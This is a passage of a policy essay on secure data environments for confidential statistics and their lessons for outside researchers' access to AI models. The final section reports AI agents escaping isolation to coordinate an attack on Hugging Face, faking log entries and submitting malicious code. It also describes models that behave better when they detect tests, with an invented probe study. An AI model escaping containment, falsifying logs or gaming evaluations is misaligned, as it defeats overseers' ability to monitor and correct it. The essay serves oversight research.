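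The figure of 24,000 may be far too high. If the matching had wrongly connected one voter in 5,300 to a noncitizen's record, those errors would have produced all 24,000. Amy O'Hara, who used to run the bureau's centre for research on administrative records, told NPR that the report included no measure of such uncertainty (*Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting*, 2026).

The usual security controls were in place. According to the report, the team worked with anonymous keys and never saw names. The bureau reviewed the tables for disclosure, rounded the counts and hid those below 15, so a reader can't identify anyone from them. These controls prevent an approved study from revealing individuals, but they don't show whether the bureau should have done the study.

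### Is it a misuse?

The published tables could qualify as statistics under the Census Bureau's own definition. The bureau tells FSRDC researchers that a statistical purpose means describing a group rather than making decisions about a particular person or business. The report counts groups of people by state and country of birth.

The report bases the bureau's legal authority on a law, first passed in 1902, that lets the bureau compile information on crime. In September, House Oversight Democrats (2026) argued that this law covers information collected in the census taken every ten years and doesn't permit the bureau to merge records from other sources. They are partisan critics, but others have also objected. In *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Richer (2026) says the bureau had never before studied the eligibility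 of individual voters in a particular election or investigated alleged voting crimes.

An outside economist would probably have found it very hard to get this study approved under the FSRDC rules on regulatory research and party affiliation, because many states record voters' party affiliation on the electoral roll.

The people who did the analysis seem to have gained access another way. A bureau employee told NPR on condition of anonymity that career civil servants hadn't done the work and that the team included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from the first Trump administration. The bureau, the think tank and the White House didn't respond to NPR's questions. House Oversight Democrats say the bureau hired such people under a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, local governments and other organisations.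 They also say at least six people with ties to the institute joined a wider project on the quality of census data. If the bureau swore them in, as Title 13 requires before anyone examines individual records, their access may have been lawful.

The bureau's safeguards against political pressure were weakening at about the same time. In late July, it made a political appointee co-chair of the committee that oversees confidentiality, which traditionally had no political appointees as permanent members. It also dropped the committee charter's requirement to reject political influence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Ex-Staffers Question Census Bureau Independence After Political Changes to Key Oversight Committee*. After the voting report came out, the Commerce Department removed its scientific integrity policy's ban on political interference, according to Wang (2026), *Trump officials cut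 political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*.

Bureau staff have now linked voters to immigration records, and the bureau has the reference file that connects each anonymous key to a person. Its leaders could therefore find out who the 24,000 people are. Title 13 would forbid them to use confidential census answers for such a search, but cameras and thin clients would not prevent it. None of this shows that the bureau has given anyone's census answers to the police or immigration officers.

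### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a service has had no incidents in n projects, and that every project has the same chance, p, of an incident. If the projects are independent of one another, the chance that all of them stay clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a clean record very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

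(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The SRS had 868 current projects in July 2026. The count doesn't show whether any of them had incidents, but if none had, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 3/868, about 0.35%, or one project in 290. The true rate could be much lower, even zero.

This calculation assumes that the agency detects every incident. If it detects only a share, d, the bound rises to 3/(n × d):

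| Share of incidents detected | Upper bound on the rate | Incidents that 868 projects could have had |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35% | 3 |
| Half | 0.7% | 6 |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 30 |
| One in a hundred | 35% | 300 |

An agency would probably notice if someone exported a large file through the official process, but it would seldom notice if a researcher told her husband about an uncleared result. A clean security record could therefore be strong evidence that no large exports occurred, but almost worthless as evidence that researchers haven't talked about uncleared results.

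The bound also covers only what has happened so far. Many of the 868 projects had been running for less than a year, so their researchers may not yet have had much to leak. Counting project-years would be fairer than counting projects.

For attacks from outside, the agency has to count years of running the system rather than project-years, because one flaw in a server can expose every project at once. Twenty years without a successful attack would still be compatible with a yearly risk of about 14%. Attackers' methods and the agency's software also change, so the early years may be poor evidence about the risk in the coming year.

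The calculation is least suited to misuse by the government, which depends on who is in power and what they want. Decades of restraint under earlier governments therefore can't be counted as independent trials.

The risk can also be large when the incident rate is low, because a single incident can be very serious. A researcher who mentions one uncleared average and a student who exports half a million health records would each count as one incident. A service would need 30,000 projects without an incident to bring the upper bound down to one project in 10,000. At the SRS's recent rate of 254 new projects a year, that would take about 118 years, even with perfect detection.

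An agency could get better evidence much sooner by staging incidents. It could ask volunteers to photograph a screen, lend a colleague a password or slip a forbidden table into a request for release, and count how many its staff caught. If they caught half, the agency would know to double its upper bound for that kind of incident. A clean record would be very weak evidence that such incidents were rare if staff caught none of the staged ones.

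## What the environments have done for research and whom they leave out

After a university opens an FSRDC, its economists, including many who never use the confidential data, publish more in leading journals. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) found this in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* by following 10,060 American economists who do mainly empirical work. Their study is the best evidence so far of how secure environments affect research.

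### What changed when a centre opened

Nagaraj and Tranchero used the opening of 31 centres at different times between 1994 and 2019 to measure how economists' output changed once their university had one. They compared this with the change over the same years at universities of similar research standing without a centre. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people who get into a research room may have had more money or better ideas to begin with.

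The comparison would be misleading if centres opened where research was about to increase anyway. Administrators and users told Nagaraj and Tranchero that openings depended a good deal on geography and on whether someone campaigned for a centre. Stanford didn't get one until 2010 because Berkeley, 40 miles away, already had one. Before the openings, the publication records of economists at future host universities also weren't improving faster than those of other economists.

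| Papers per economist per year | Average | Increase with a centre | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using confidential FSRDC data | 0.005 | 0.006 | 116% |
| Citing research based on such data | 0.041 | 0.011 | 26% |
| In 19 leading journals | 0.126 | 0.023 | 18% |
| Cited in policy documents | 0.252 | 0.036 | 14% |

The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers are small. A university with 43 empirical economists would publish about one more paper a year in a leading journal and one more paper using confidential data every four years. The estimate for leading journals is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 31%.

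### Gains for people who never use the data

The increase in leading-journal papers is four times the increase in papers that use the data, so direct use can't explain most of it. When Nagaraj and Tranchero removed everyone who had published with FSRDC data, more than three-quarters of the effect on leading journals remained.

Economists may learn from colleagues who use the data. Someone who hears a seminar on factory records may take up a related question or try the same method on records that are easier to get. Economists with a new centre wrote more on topics common in FSRDC research and mentioned administrative data from other sources about 55% more often. The gains appeared only among people who cited FSRDC research or had many colleagues using the data. The citation result is weaker than it looks, because people who publish more have more chances to cite FSRDC research.

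The effect is unlikely to be due entirely to universities investing in applied economics at the same time as they opened centres. Economists at other universities in the same city gained too. Theorists at the host universities didn't gain, and empirical economists in fields where the data are most useful gained more than those in other fields.

Whether the centres are worth their cost depends partly on the indirect gains. Nagaraj and Tranchero estimate that $100,000 spent on a centre shared by a medium-sized consortium produces 3.14 additional papers in leading journals, compared with 0.48 for the same amount in research grants to economists. If only papers using the data counted, the first figure would be at most about 0.8, even before excluding the many that don't appear in leading journals. Excluding them could eliminate the centres' advantage over grants.

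The study covers only economists and ends in 2019. It therefore omits health researchers and demographers, and it can't show what home access has changed.

### Findings that depended on the records

In 2009 Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow published a study of why factories in China and India produced less than American ones with the same resources. If an additional worker would produce much more at one factory than at another, moving workers to the first would raise total output. Industry averages don't show such differences, so Hsieh and Klenow needed records on individual factories, including confidential American ones as a benchmark. They estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by up to 50% in China and 60% in India if those countries distributed labour and capital among factories as the United States did.

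The paper gave economists a way to measure how much a country loses when its better firms can't grow, and many later studies built on it. By the end of 2019, more than 640 policy documents had cited it. Hsieh had learned about the data from a graduate student at Berkeley, where the centre had been open for years. Klenow, who was at Stanford, told Nagaraj and Tranchero that he didn't think he would have started the paper without a co-author at Berkeley.

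Factory records also changed trade theory. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2024), in *U.S. Census Data in Economic Research*, recount how Bernard and Jensen used them to establish basic facts about exporters. Those facts inspired Marc Melitz's 2003 model, in which firms in the same industry differ in productivity and only the more productive ones export. Melitz's model is now perhaps the standard model of international trade. Published industry totals couldn't have led to it, because they don't show which factories export.

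Famous successes are weak evidence about the typical project. In *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) examined all 589 papers they could find that used the Census Bureau's confidential data between 1991 and 2019. These papers were 50% more likely than the same authors' other papers to appear in one of the top five economics journals, and they received 28% more citations than the authors' other papers in the same journal. Policy documents cited 75% of the 589 papers, compared with 44% of economics papers overall.

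This comparison accounts for who wrote a paper but not how good the idea was. An economist who expects to wait most of a year for access will probably save the effort for her best question, and the resulting paper might have done well with other data too. A policy citation also shows only that someone writing about policy found the paper relevant, not that the policy changed.

### What the agencies get back

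By law, the Census Bureau can admit outside researchers only if their work benefits its programmes, but this benefit is much less well documented than the benefit to economics.

According to Nagaraj and Tranchero, FSRDC users and bureau staff have improved existing databases and created new ones in the course of their research. For example, they redesigned the Longitudinal Business Database and set up a survey of how American firms manage their operations. This work benefits everyone who later uses the data, including the bureau.

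The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Highlights*, revised in February 2026, also lists better data and new statistical methods among the results of FSRDC research. But Nagaraj and Tranchero left such benefits out of their calculation because they couldn't measure them. Outsiders would struggle to measure them too, since the technical reports in which researchers document errors stay with the bureau. Even the required public working papers are an incomplete record, because the bureau has difficulty enforcing the requirement.

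A yearly count of the errors that researchers reported and the bureau corrected would be more informative than a few examples. Without one, it's hard to tell whether most projects help the bureau or just satisfy the rule on paper.

### Distance is worse without money

In Nagaraj and Tranchero's study, 79% of the economists never worked at an institution with its own centre, and fewer than 4% ever published with the data. Use fell by more than half within the first 50 miles from a centre. Several administrators said a one-hour commute was enough to stop someone from applying.

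A professor who works far from a secure room can use a grant to hire an assistant, help him get Special Sworn Status and send him there. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that data users more than five miles from a host institution were mainly people with outside funding. An economist whose university doesn't belong to a consortium also usually has to pay a fee, which Nagaraj and Tranchero put at $15,000 to $20,000 a year.

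Most consortium members are rich research universities. Castro (2024), in *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, counted 125 members. Of these, 78 were universities in the highest category of research activity, only four were in the next category and five were master's-level institutions. Castro, a Census Bureau official, attributes this to sensible requirements for hosts, which had to show existing demand, find someone to lead the centre and secure funding. All three are easier for a university that already has many well-funded researchers.

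Amy O'Hara, who directs Georgetown University's centre, called it "ridiculous" in Mathematica's *Expanding Data Access for Researchers* that most centres were on the coasts or at elite universities. Nagaraj and Tranchero, by contrast, found that less research-intensive universities had gained centres at the same pace as more prestigious ones. Their study mostly covers universities that award doctorates, so access could be fairly even among those and still leave out teaching colleges and city governments.

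Papers using the data were more likely than other papers to have an established author and, by a smaller margin, one from an elite department. In Nagaraj and colleagues' 2026 analysis, 59% of papers using the data had an author who had already published in a top-five journal, compared with 38% of other papers. For authors from top-ten departments, the figures were 42% and 35%.

### What people outside the network want

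In 2023 the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics commissioned a study of researchers whom the FSRDCs don't reach. *Project Update Webinar* (America's DataHub Consortium, 2024) reports preliminary results from a survey of 360 people, who rated each form of access from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

| | Minority-serving universities and colleges | Predominantly white universities and colleges | Outside academia |
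|---|---|---|---|
| Can easily find information about the FSRDCs | 29% | 55% | 29% |
| Usefulness of access in person | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Usefulness of access online | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

All three groups strongly preferred online access, which isn't surprising because the question involved no trade-off. The gap in information is more revealing, and it would cost little to reduce. In interviews for another study, Berning and colleagues found that researchers often learned about restricted data by word of mouth, which helps people whose colleagues already use the data.

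The survey team recruited people by e-mail and through existing FSRDC networks, so the respondents may have been more interested than most. Only 38 came from predominantly white institutions. Fewer charities and governments took part than the team expected, apparently because they didn't think the centres offered them anything relevant. Some academics in the focus groups found the idea of mentoring condescending, according to the project's lessons learned, published by America's DataHub Consortium. They were already trained researchers but didn't know how the FSRDCs work.

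Castro expected the full report in February 2025, but America's DataHub Consortium's *site map* lists no final report for the project.

### Students, newcomers and researchers abroad

The delays are hardest on people with deadlines. One person with experience of the centres told Nagaraj and Tranchero that it would be "dangerous" for a new assistant professor to rely on FSRDC data to get tenure, the permanent post that depends on publishing within a few years. The person said it could work well for someone who had started using the data as a graduate student and already had projects under way. Students at universities with a centre therefore have an advantage that can last well into their careers.

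A doctoral student from abroad has even less time. Because of the residence rule, she can't qualify for Special Sworn Status until she has been in the United States for three years, while an American classmate can apply in the first year. If her clearance then takes four months, she has about 20 months left of a five-year programme to do her research and get the results released.

An economist who lives and works abroad can join an FSRDC project only as a collaborator who sees cleared results. Americans have better access to German data, because the FDZ has sites in the United States and accepts programs for remote execution. Some of the people Nagaraj and Tranchero interviewed thought that American researchers were using more foreign data because the FSRDCs were so much trouble. This makes little difference to an economist who can test a general theory with data from any country, but it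 leaves the United States with less research on its own economy.

It is harder to judge who misses out in Britain and Germany, because the totals for SRS projects and FDZ users don't include people who gave up or never applied. Neither country's system has an equivalent of the American residence rule, so newcomers probably do better there.

### Checking results that others can't rerun

If the economist publishes a surprising result about factory closures, a critic can't download her data and rerun the analysis. *An Open Science Platform for the Next Generation of Data* (2015) argues that science can correct itself only if data, "not just summary conclusions", are open to independent scrutiny. In *Make Research Data Public?* (Sedransk et al., 2010), journal editors and statisticians discuss whether journals should require authors to publish their data. A journal with that requirement would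 have to reject any paper based on confidential census records.

The critic can apply for access, but the American rules make this unattractive. Applicants have to wait, and a replication has to benefit the Census Bureau, but repeating published estimates doesn't obviously produce new ones. A replication that found errors in the bureau's data would qualify more easily than one that found errors in the economist's reasoning. Britain's rules are better on this point because they explicitly count checking earlier research as a public good.

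Even a critic with access might be unable to publish her findings. If she discovers that the economist wrongly included two firms, a disclosure officer might refuse to release the corrected average, whether she or the economist requests it.

Journals can ask authors to publish their code, which the bureau will release after a review. Readers can then check whether the code does what the paper describes, and find mistakes such as a wrongly defined variable. But they can't check whether it produces the published numbers, or whether the result depends on a few unusual records.

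Someone who already has access could rerun the code and certify that the numbers match. In France, an agency called cascad does this with confidential data held at CASD. A certified rerun catches missing files and copying errors, but it repeats any mistake in the program itself. To find those mistakes, a critic must be able to change the program and try other assumptions on the real records.

Critics without access to the data can still dispute a study's method. For example, any economist can debate how to measure a region's exposure to Chinese imports. Similar results from another country's records would also make a finding more credible, although different results might only reflect differences between the countries.

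### Access for insiders or for nobody

Researchers who gain access to secure environments can publish better papers, which help them win the grants and jobs that make it easier to gain access again. They are also best placed to check one another's results, but they may be reluctant to criticise colleagues who work in the same room and belong to the same consortium.

There is some evidence that easier access would bring in different people. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan found that when satellite images from NASA's Landsat programme became easier to get, the quantity and quality of research rose, and scientists with fewer resources benefited disproportionately. But agencies can't release tax returns as freely as satellite images, because they have promised to keep them confidential.

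Defenders of secure environments can reply that outsiders would otherwise often have no access at all. A public file isn't always a good substitute. The US tax authority's statistics division, for example, has progressively restricted and distorted its public data to protect privacy, according to *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021). Before the Census Bureau had regional centres, researchers had to travel to its headquarters, which presumably favoured insiders even more.

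This is a good argument for having secure environments, but it doesn't justify every rule that keeps people out of them. The Census Bureau could waive fees for researchers from poorer institutions, accept replication as a benefit in its own right, or let more people start from home, all without publishing any records. Some of these changes would cost money or add risk. Nagaraj and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that agencies have little incentive to accept either, because they bear the expense and risk of access while society gets most of the benefits. An agency that weighs only its own interests will therefore tend to admit too few people.

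## What this experience shows about on-site access to AI models

AI safety researchers have a problem much like the economist's. The companies that build the most capable AI models keep the weights on their own servers, and most outsiders can only send a model text and read its replies. A few companies have begun to give selected outsiders deeper access in an environment controlled by the company or a trusted host. This on-site access resembles an FSRDC because the researcher comes to the material and leaves with checked results.

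### What a public interface hides

Suppose a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests in a row. It may refuse such requests from anybody, or only when they look like a test. The replies are the same either way. A researcher who can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, might be able to tell which is happening.

Other questions need other kinds of access:

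| Question | Access needed | Why replies aren't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model behave differently when it detects a test? | Activations | Different internal causes can produce the same reply |
| How easily could someone train the safeguards away? | Permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further | Sending questions doesn't change the model |
| Is the model unable to help with an attack, or only refusing? | A version without safeguards | A refusal hides what the model could do |
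| Did the model solve a test or remember the answers? | Training data | The answer is correct either way |

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists similar needs and adds access to earlier versions of a model, which companies often withdraw when they release a new one. It also points out that researchers can use a base model, the version before a company trains it to be a helpful assistant, without receiving the weights. Researchers don't need the weights to see activations either, since the company can run the model and show them the numbers.

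### From research interfaces to clean rooms

Bucknall and Trager set out an early version of this idea in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). Under structured access, outsiders work with a model through a controlled interface instead of getting a copy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their report for the point that companies' existing interfaces were too shallow and inflexible for much outside research. The 2024 paper left open how much each kind of access increases the risk of theft.

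Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, in which an auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. "White-box" access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it carries less risk and tests the system as it would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since black-box tests are a good way to find out what a product does but a poor way to find out why.

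Two papers from January 2026 describe the access evaluators were getting. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to study it as separate needs, and finds that evaluators often get only black-box access and a few days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls black-box access typical. It describes "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and "clean teams", people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. A clean room is more or less an FSRDC. Statistical agencies need clean teams less, because the Census Bureau doesn't compete with the universities that employ its researchers.

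### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on hacking exercises. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reported that later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called for independent researchers to conduct or review investigations of the most serious incidents. OpenAI let METR attempt such an investigation or review.

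METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms of on-site access. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

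The visitors couldn't search OpenAI's systems, though they could ask for data and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it. METR could therefore read what the agents had done but couldn't change the instructions and see whether the agents would do it again.

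Unlike an economist in an FSRDC, who can count the firms in her file, METR first had to find out whether OpenAI had given it the right transcripts. On the first two visits it had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search may have missed agents that saw the plan and declined to join. After METR reported the gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. METR then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

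OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. METR's private version had over 100 verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. Apart from this limit and the removals noted in the report, METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR also says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its findings, but an evaluator's hope of being invited back can influence a report even if the company has no veto.

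### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

METR spent longer at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

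Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but held back much of the evidence, whereas the Census Bureau releases an economist's numbers and leaves the conclusions to her. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, since details of computing power and methods would help them. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

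These terms allowed criticism. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both reviews are evidence that an evaluator can disagree in public and still be invited back, but they don't show what METR might have written if it hadn't needed the company's invitation.

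Anthropic has since made the arrangement more permanent. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. As a precedent, he cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On October 15, the company announced that it had started providing this access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows that material to evaluators instead.

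Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for a law on frontier AI. The others concern risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the pace of development. A legal duty to admit evaluators would be a large change, because each company now decides whom to admit and on what terms.

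Governments have some access too. According to Anthropic's own assessment of the incident, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give evaluators adequate resources.

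All these arrangements are for evaluators, who check a model or a company's claims about it. An academic with her own research question needs something closer to an FSRDC, where she can apply for access by proposing a project.

### An interpretability team studies an unreleased model

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. Suppose three of them want to know whether an unreleased model detects tests and behaves better when it does. The case and its figures are invented, but some of the terms come from METR's experience.

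The host approves people before telling them anything about the model. It checks their identities, their employers and whether they own shares in an AI company. They then take a course on the rules and sign a contract before learning the model's codename and basic design. METR (2026) says it protects companies' secrets in a similar way. It has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

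The team then submits a short proposal for one project on one version of the model. The team asks to read the activations and change them while the model runs, but not to copy the weights. The developer has to keep that version unchanged until the study ends, or the first results wouldn't be comparable with the last.

The researchers work in a locked room on thin clients. The model runs on the developer's servers, in a project space that only the three of them can open. Their experiment has five steps:

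1. They write 2,000 prompts. Half look like safety tests and half like ordinary requests.
2. They run the model on each prompt and save the activations from one layer, one of the stages through which a model processes text, at the end of the prompt.
3. They train a probe, a simple formula that weighs these numbers and guesses which kind of prompt the model was reading.
4. They try the probe on new prompts written by other people.
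5. They send the model harmful requests, first normally and then while suppressing the pattern that the probe found.

Step four matters because this model produces 10,000 numbers for each prompt. A formula that weighs that many numbers can almost always sort just 2,000 prompts perfectly, even if their labels are random. Testing the formula on new prompts shows whether it has found a real pattern.

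The probe classifies 94% of the new prompts correctly. The model helps with 2% of harmful requests that look like tests, but with 9% when the researchers suppress the pattern. Tampering with a model's activations might make it behave worse in general, so they also suppress a random pattern of the same strength, and the figure stays at 2%. The company's ordinary safety tests have therefore probably made the model look safer than it is.

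The team now wants to publish:

| Material | What it could give away | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| The figures of 94%, 2% and 9% | Almost nothing about how the model works | Release |
| The layer with the clearest pattern | How many layers the model has | Release as a rough fraction of the model's depth |
| The probe itself | The size of a layer | Keep it in the room for later researchers |
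| Harmful requests that worked | A way to misuse the model after its release | Withhold until the developer has fixed the problem |
| The model's written reasoning | Training methods, and text for training a rival model | Release a few extracts and paraphrase others |

The first row is the easiest to clear on security grounds and would probably damage the company's reputation the most. If the developer is the only reviewer, it has an incentive to find something confidential in that row.

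### What carries over from the statistical agencies

Central hosting and thin clients should protect model weights even better than they protect census records. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, makes a two-terabyte file. If each screen shows 2,500 bytes of it, encoded as 5,000 characters, the file fills 800 million screens. A researcher who photographed one screen every five seconds would need about 127 years to copy it, compared with 28 hours for the million census records in the earlier example.

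A limit on export size is also more useful for AI models than at UK Biobank, where even a small file can hold a lot of information. A thief would need 200,000 exports of 10 megabytes each to take out a two-terabyte model, and most of the pieces would be of little use without the rest.

Named projects carry over easily to AI models. They give the developer a list of who saw what, and they stop a team that came to study one model from examining another. The rule against internet access matters more than it does in an FSRDC because an AI agent, unlike a census record, may act on its own. A secure environment for models has to contain the model as well as the researchers' files, and every shared service is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents, for example, communicated through a shared store of software packages.

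Logs need more protection for the same reason. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it studied contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones. An FSRDC user can't edit the Census Bureau's record of what she did. A host for AI models would have to keep its logs where neither the researcher nor the model could reach them.

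### Where the comparison strains

A statistical agency can make its data less sensitive, as the FDZ does for its remote desktop. A developer can't do much of this to a model, because researchers who studied altered weights would be studying a different model. Developers can therefore hardly rely on "safe data", one of the Five Safes.

Most breaches in a research room would expose a few people or firms, but one stolen copy of the weights gives away the whole model, and the developer can't take it back. Thefts this damaging are rare, so a host would have to run for a very long time without one before its record was much evidence about the risk. The thief is more likely to be an outsider who breaks into the servers, as someone did at the Census Bureau in 2020.

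Secrets small enough to remember are harder to protect than the weights. An economist who memorises one firm's payroll learns only about that firm, but a visitor to an AI company might hear in one sentence how much computing power a model took to train, or which method improved it. Thin clients cannot prevent this, so the worked case begins with checks on employers and shareholdings.

The cost of computing is another difference. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days, mostly because it needed AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. That is nearly as much as an FSRDC with a student intern pays the Census Bureau in five years. OpenAI also raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens, or pieces of text, a minute. Few universities could buy this much computing. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that academics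 have the expertise and independence to examine large models, and presents structured access as a way for them to do so, but raises the question of how to keep that access from going mainly to well-off institutions. The FSRDCs haven't solved that problem, even though their computing is cheap.

The tools may also be compromised. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model's summaries tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. A model from another company might have been a better choice, but OpenAI would then have had to send its secrets to a competitor. A host could avoid sharing secrets by running an openly available model on its own servers.

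Results are also harder to check for secrets. A disclosure officer can count the firms behind an average and apply a rule, but no count shows whether a paragraph of a model's reasoning reveals a training method. The reviewer has to know the developer's secrets, and so usually works for the developer. The Census Bureau has its own interests when it judges proposals, but it can benefit when a researcher finds errors in its data, while an AI company may lose customers over a finding like the 9% in the worked case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this objection to letting AI companies police themselves and notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

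### Thirty-one weeks is several models

The Census Bureau's estimates add up to 31 to 35 weeks from application to first results, not counting the research itself. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A team that applied in mid-December to study it under the American rules would have received its first results between July 20 and August 17, 2026, even if the analysis had taken no time.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex by February, and METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, according to a July report by eWEEK (2026). The team would have been reporting on a model at least two versions out of date. Results on an unreleased model would come too late to affect the decision to release it. Amodei's November outline includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That wait is much shorter than 31 weeks (217 days).

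METR's work shows that on-site access can be much faster. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and published on August 26, ten days after its last visit. Its assessment at Anthropic took about twelve weeks from the first day to publication. Both companies dealt with a few people from an organisation they already knew, so a service open to strangers would be slower.

Background checks take three to four months, the longest stage of the American wait, and don't depend on which dataset the researcher wants. A host could do these checks before the model exists, much as Britain accredits researchers separately from their projects. That would still leave up to 12 weeks for the proposal and six for the results, or 18 weeks in all. For access to be useful before a release, the host would have to decide on proposals in a week or two and clear simple results in days. It could do this for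 standard experiments, such as training a probe on a fixed set of prompts, and take longer over unusual ones.

A slower service would suit older models. Researchers who want to develop a method or track how a behaviour changes between generations don't need the newest version. An old model's weights are also less valuable to a thief. Companies would have to keep these models available, which they often don't. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would be an obvious candidate for such a service, under strict controls.

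### Who should host the room

The case for a developer-run room is mainly practical. The weights don't have to be moved, the computers are already there, and the people who built the model can answer questions. METR found its conversations with OpenAI's researchers helpful, and a remote archive couldn't have offered those conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have also shown that a company can set up such access in weeks.

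The case against this arrangement is that the company can end it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, too few staff, and close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself has disclosed those ties. The comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR's need for good relations with companies influenced the design of the project, which offered them a "silent exit", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity. But METR sent the companies its draft a week before publication to notify them, not to get their approval.

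Funding creates a similar problem. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR takes no payment but accepts free computing.

A government host could have powers that no nonprofit has. A law could require companies to provide access, and it could punish researchers who leak, as American law does for people with Special Sworn Status. But a government host could also run short of staff, as some statistical agencies did in 2025, when they stopped reviewing applications. A government may also want the models for itself, or dislike what researchers find. If it collected weights from several companies in one place, that place would be a very attractive target. The British institute's test shows that a public body, too,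 can have trouble containing a model.

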